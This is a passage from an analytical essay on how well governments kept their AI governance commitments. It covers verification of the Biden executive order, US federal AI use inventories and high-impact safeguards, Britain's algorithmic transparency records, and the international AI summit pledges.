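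The reviews may not have driven completion, either. Most governments did not know that reviewers would return after the second year, yet the share of promises completed roughly doubled in the typical country. Vossler and Foti conclude that dropping the first-year check on completion would probably do little harm. This evidence is weak, because officials would naturally finish many items in a two-year plan during its second year, and governments knew they would face at least one review. Still, it suggests that better-written promises would have achieved more than extra reports on the existing ones.

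### Dated tasks in American orders on AI

The US government has a poor record on its early AI commitments. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, looked for public evidence that officials had carried out 45 requirements from presidential orders of 2019 and 2020 and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They could confirm fewer than 40 per cent. Nearly half of the agencies they checked had not published the required list of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Agencies may have completed some other tasks without announcing them, but those that did not publish a list failed to meet that requirement.

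Congress responded to this research, and to growing press attention, by holding hearings and asking agencies for regular updates, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024). Ho is a senior fellow at HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was much easier to check than its predecessors because its 150 requirements made clear who had to do what, often with a deadline in days.

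The White House published status reports after 90, 180 and 270 days, each announcing that agencies had completed all the tasks due. After a year, its *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed more than one hundred tasks, all on schedule.

Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* checked the first two of these reports against public evidence. At day 90, the White House counted 21 of the tasks due as complete, but the researchers could confirm that agencies had fully carried out only 11. Eight more were in progress, and the researchers found no conclusive evidence for the other two. At day 180, they confirmed 49 of 69, or 71 per cent.

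Some of the gap comes from justified secrecy. Homeland Security assessed AI risks to critical infrastructure but did not publish details that attackers could have used. Other gaps are harder to excuse. The White House reported that the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI, but the researchers found no other mention of its creation. In other cases the White House counted a task as complete after only a first step. The State Department had started a pilot scheme for renewing visas inside the United States, but it also had to keep enough visa appointments available for AI experts, which takes continuing work.

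An agency could finish a task on time and still use AI much as before. Biden's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, required them to publish plans for complying with its AI policy. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86 per cent of large agencies had filed a plan or a statement about their use of AI. Only 12 per cent of the agencies covered by the 2019 order had published the plans it required. The comparison is rough because the two groups of agencies differ, but the improvement in filing is large.

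The contents were thinner. The researchers examined the plans of 42 agencies:

| What the plan contained | Agencies |
|---|---|
| An internal body to govern AI | 37 |
| Internal guidance on generative AI | 25 |
| Safeguards and oversight for it | 14 |
| Details of how the safeguards work | 9 |

Agencies also had to appoint chief AI officers. Of the officers they named publicly, 89 per cent already had another senior job. Sixty-five per cent of agencies did not ask Congress for money specifically for AI.

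### What the revocation ended

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. This ended the remaining deadlines, the status reports, and the instruction to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. The department had proposed a rule for regular reports but had not finished it. Three days later Trump signed a new order, reprinted by CustomsMobile, that gave officials 180 days to write an AI action plan. The White House published the plan that July.

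Trump's OMB kept federal agencies' chief AI officers and yearly inventories of AI uses, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Congress had written the inventories into law in December 2022, in the same defence bill that created the repository for mandated reports, so a president could not abolish them by executive order. Congress had written no such statute for the duty on AI companies, which lasted less than fifteen months.

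### The inventories of government AI

The consolidated inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, from office chatbots to software that helps read breast scans. It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. For most ordinary commercial software, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an agency only to certify that it uses the product.

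Brookings puts the growth in reported AI use cases since 2024 at 69 per cent, and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105 per cent. The figures differ because they start from different totals for 2024. Neither measures how much the government's use of AI grew. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the total increase by Brookings' count. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had changed what it reported and had made no major change in how it used AI.

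The inventories matter most for "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is the principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. In April 2025, OMB set minimum practices that require agencies to test these systems before use, assess their likely impact, watch for harm, train staff and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

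Unlike the status reports under Biden's order, this rule attached a consequence to what agencies did. It had a weak start, and Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information in the 2025 inventory. As the deadline passed, FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a wide range of responses.

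| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Withdrew some systems | Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguards for 90 systems and retired or pulled back four others |
| Removed the high-impact label | Energy (two systems), Environmental Protection Agency (one) |
| Posted no update | Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services |

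The new label may be correct for the two Energy Department systems, which were general Microsoft assistants at a national laboratory and may not be used for important decisions. But the agency chooses the label, and the label determines whether the safeguards apply. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found that 32 systems had lost their higher-risk status, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, while eight had gained it. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on Biden's AI policies, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge when a decision involves both a person and a system.

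Homeland Security, whose tools include an app that lets officers identify people from a photograph, updated its inventory in July, three months late. It had completed most of the safeguard entries for its high-impact systems. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department lowered the rating of a border agency's identity app without giving a reason and deleted its earlier description of the app's safeguards. The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, changed the status of a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot", a stage at which the minimum practices may not apply. It also revealed that a translation system for immigration interviews had been running for a year before the inventory showed this.

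ICE also retired two high-impact systems. One, in use since 2019, had scored immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Retiring it changed ICE's practice, unless the agency has replaced the score with something similar. The inventory does not include a reason for the decision, so any of the deadline, the publicity or disappointment with the tool could have caused it.

### Checks by auditors and inspectors

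An AI inventory doesn't show what an agency has left out. The Small Business Administration, which guarantees loans to small firms, published its first inventory in March 2026, although presidents and Congress had been developing the requirement since 2020. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that they could not determine why the agency had not published one earlier, citing missing records and staff turnover, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

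The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to its staff and files, went further in September. It found that a pilot project for detecting fraud in pandemic loans was missing from the inventory. Managers argued that the project was not high-impact, though its model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The agency had also never convened its AI governance board. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the watchdog will close them only when it sees evidence that the agency has acted.

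The American record supports the case for supervision better than it supports either rival view. Agencies published much more after researchers had counted the gaps and Congress had asked about them, and finding the fraud project took an inspector who could question managers. The changed labels and empty plans show that the sceptics are right about much of the paperwork. But agencies also withdrew some systems when a rule required it, which the sceptics would not have predicted.

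GAO and the inspectors general can publish findings and recommend changes, but unlike a judge, they cannot fine an agency or order it to switch a system off. In an earlier review of 23 agencies, GAO made 35 recommendations and told 15 agencies to correct or complete their inventories. Years later, it was still asking the IRS for basic quality checks on its inventory. Reporters and auditors have traced what agencies file and, in a few cases, which systems they switched off. They have not traced what happened to the people whose loans, visas or medical scans these systems handle, so their evidence cannot show whether the safeguards led to fewer wrong decisions.

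### Britain's transparency records

Britain published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. It is a form on which public bodies explain what an algorithmic tool does and how it affects decisions, and the completed records go into a public repository. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. Departments can withhold some information, such as details that would harm law enforcement or help people game a system.

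| Date | Records published |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 6 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| April 2026 | 125 |
| Later in 2026 | 136 |

The first two figures come from Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the third from *Designing transparency for government AI*, and the last from Tesseract Academy's undated count, *Algorithmic transparency corpus*.

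The mandate alone produced few records. According to *How is AI being used in UK government?*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, departments had added only two in 2024 before the *Guardian* reported on the shortage that November. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, admitted to the newspaper that the public sector had not taken transparency about algorithms seriously enough. The government released a batch of new records on 17 December. It then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year, and it did.

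This is fair evidence that publicity moves governments to act, since the rise came just after a newspaper story and a minister's embarrassment. But the rule, the coverage and the deadline arrived within two years of one another, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Officials told the *Guardian* in November that more records were due shortly, so some of the December batch was presumably already in preparation.

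The promise Britain kept was also narrow, covering only tools that departments had identified themselves and leaving out the public bodies attached to them. In February 2026 a minister still described the scheme as a "phased mandatory rollout", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Britain has no published equivalent of the Small Business Administration finding, which an outsider with access made by looking for tools missing from the agency's list.

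A record also doesn't show that a department changed the tool it describes. The Government Digital Service says in *Working in the open* that it assessed in March 2026 how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Trust is a reasonable aim, but people could come to trust a tool that still makes the same mistakes. A better test would compare tools before and after their records were published, and count how many tools departments had corrected or withdrawn.

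### Pledges at the AI summits

Agencies in Washington and London have to fill in a form, but states have no comparable reporting duty for the promises they have made to one another at AI summits.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to cooperate on identifying AI risks and to develop policies to deal with them. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds at which a model's risks become severe and produce proposals before the next summit. This was the closest any summit came to a measurable promise by states. Companies also made their own pledges in Seoul. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 dealt mostly with spreading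 the benefits of AI through voluntary projects.

None of these texts requires a state to report on what it has done. Most of the promises are to cooperate, discuss or support, so a reviewer could not readily say which governments had failed to keep them. Some visible results did follow. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and an international panel of experts, which the Bletchley participants agreed to support, published full reports on the science of AI safety in January 2025 and February 2026. Those reports cover what AI can do and how it might cause harm, but do not include ratings of governments.

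The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it is applying the treaty. The treaty is too new for those reports to show anything about governments' conduct.

The newest pledge gives reviewers even less to check than the thresholds promised in Seoul. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

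A signatory that arranges no outside testing can say that testing was not appropriate. The promise to share alerts would be easier to check if the signatories published how many they had sent and an outsider compared that number with incidents that became public. The Paris Call is less than a month old, so it has no record to judge. The earlier summits are older, but without progress reports they can't be used to test any of the three views. Governments might have done little because nobody checked, or because they had never promised much.

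On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The framework's effect would depend largely on whether the overseers could judge an individual government's plan, as Britain's climate committee can and the reviewers under the Paris Agreement cannot. Governments would have to agree to that, and there is little sign in the summit texts that they would. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.
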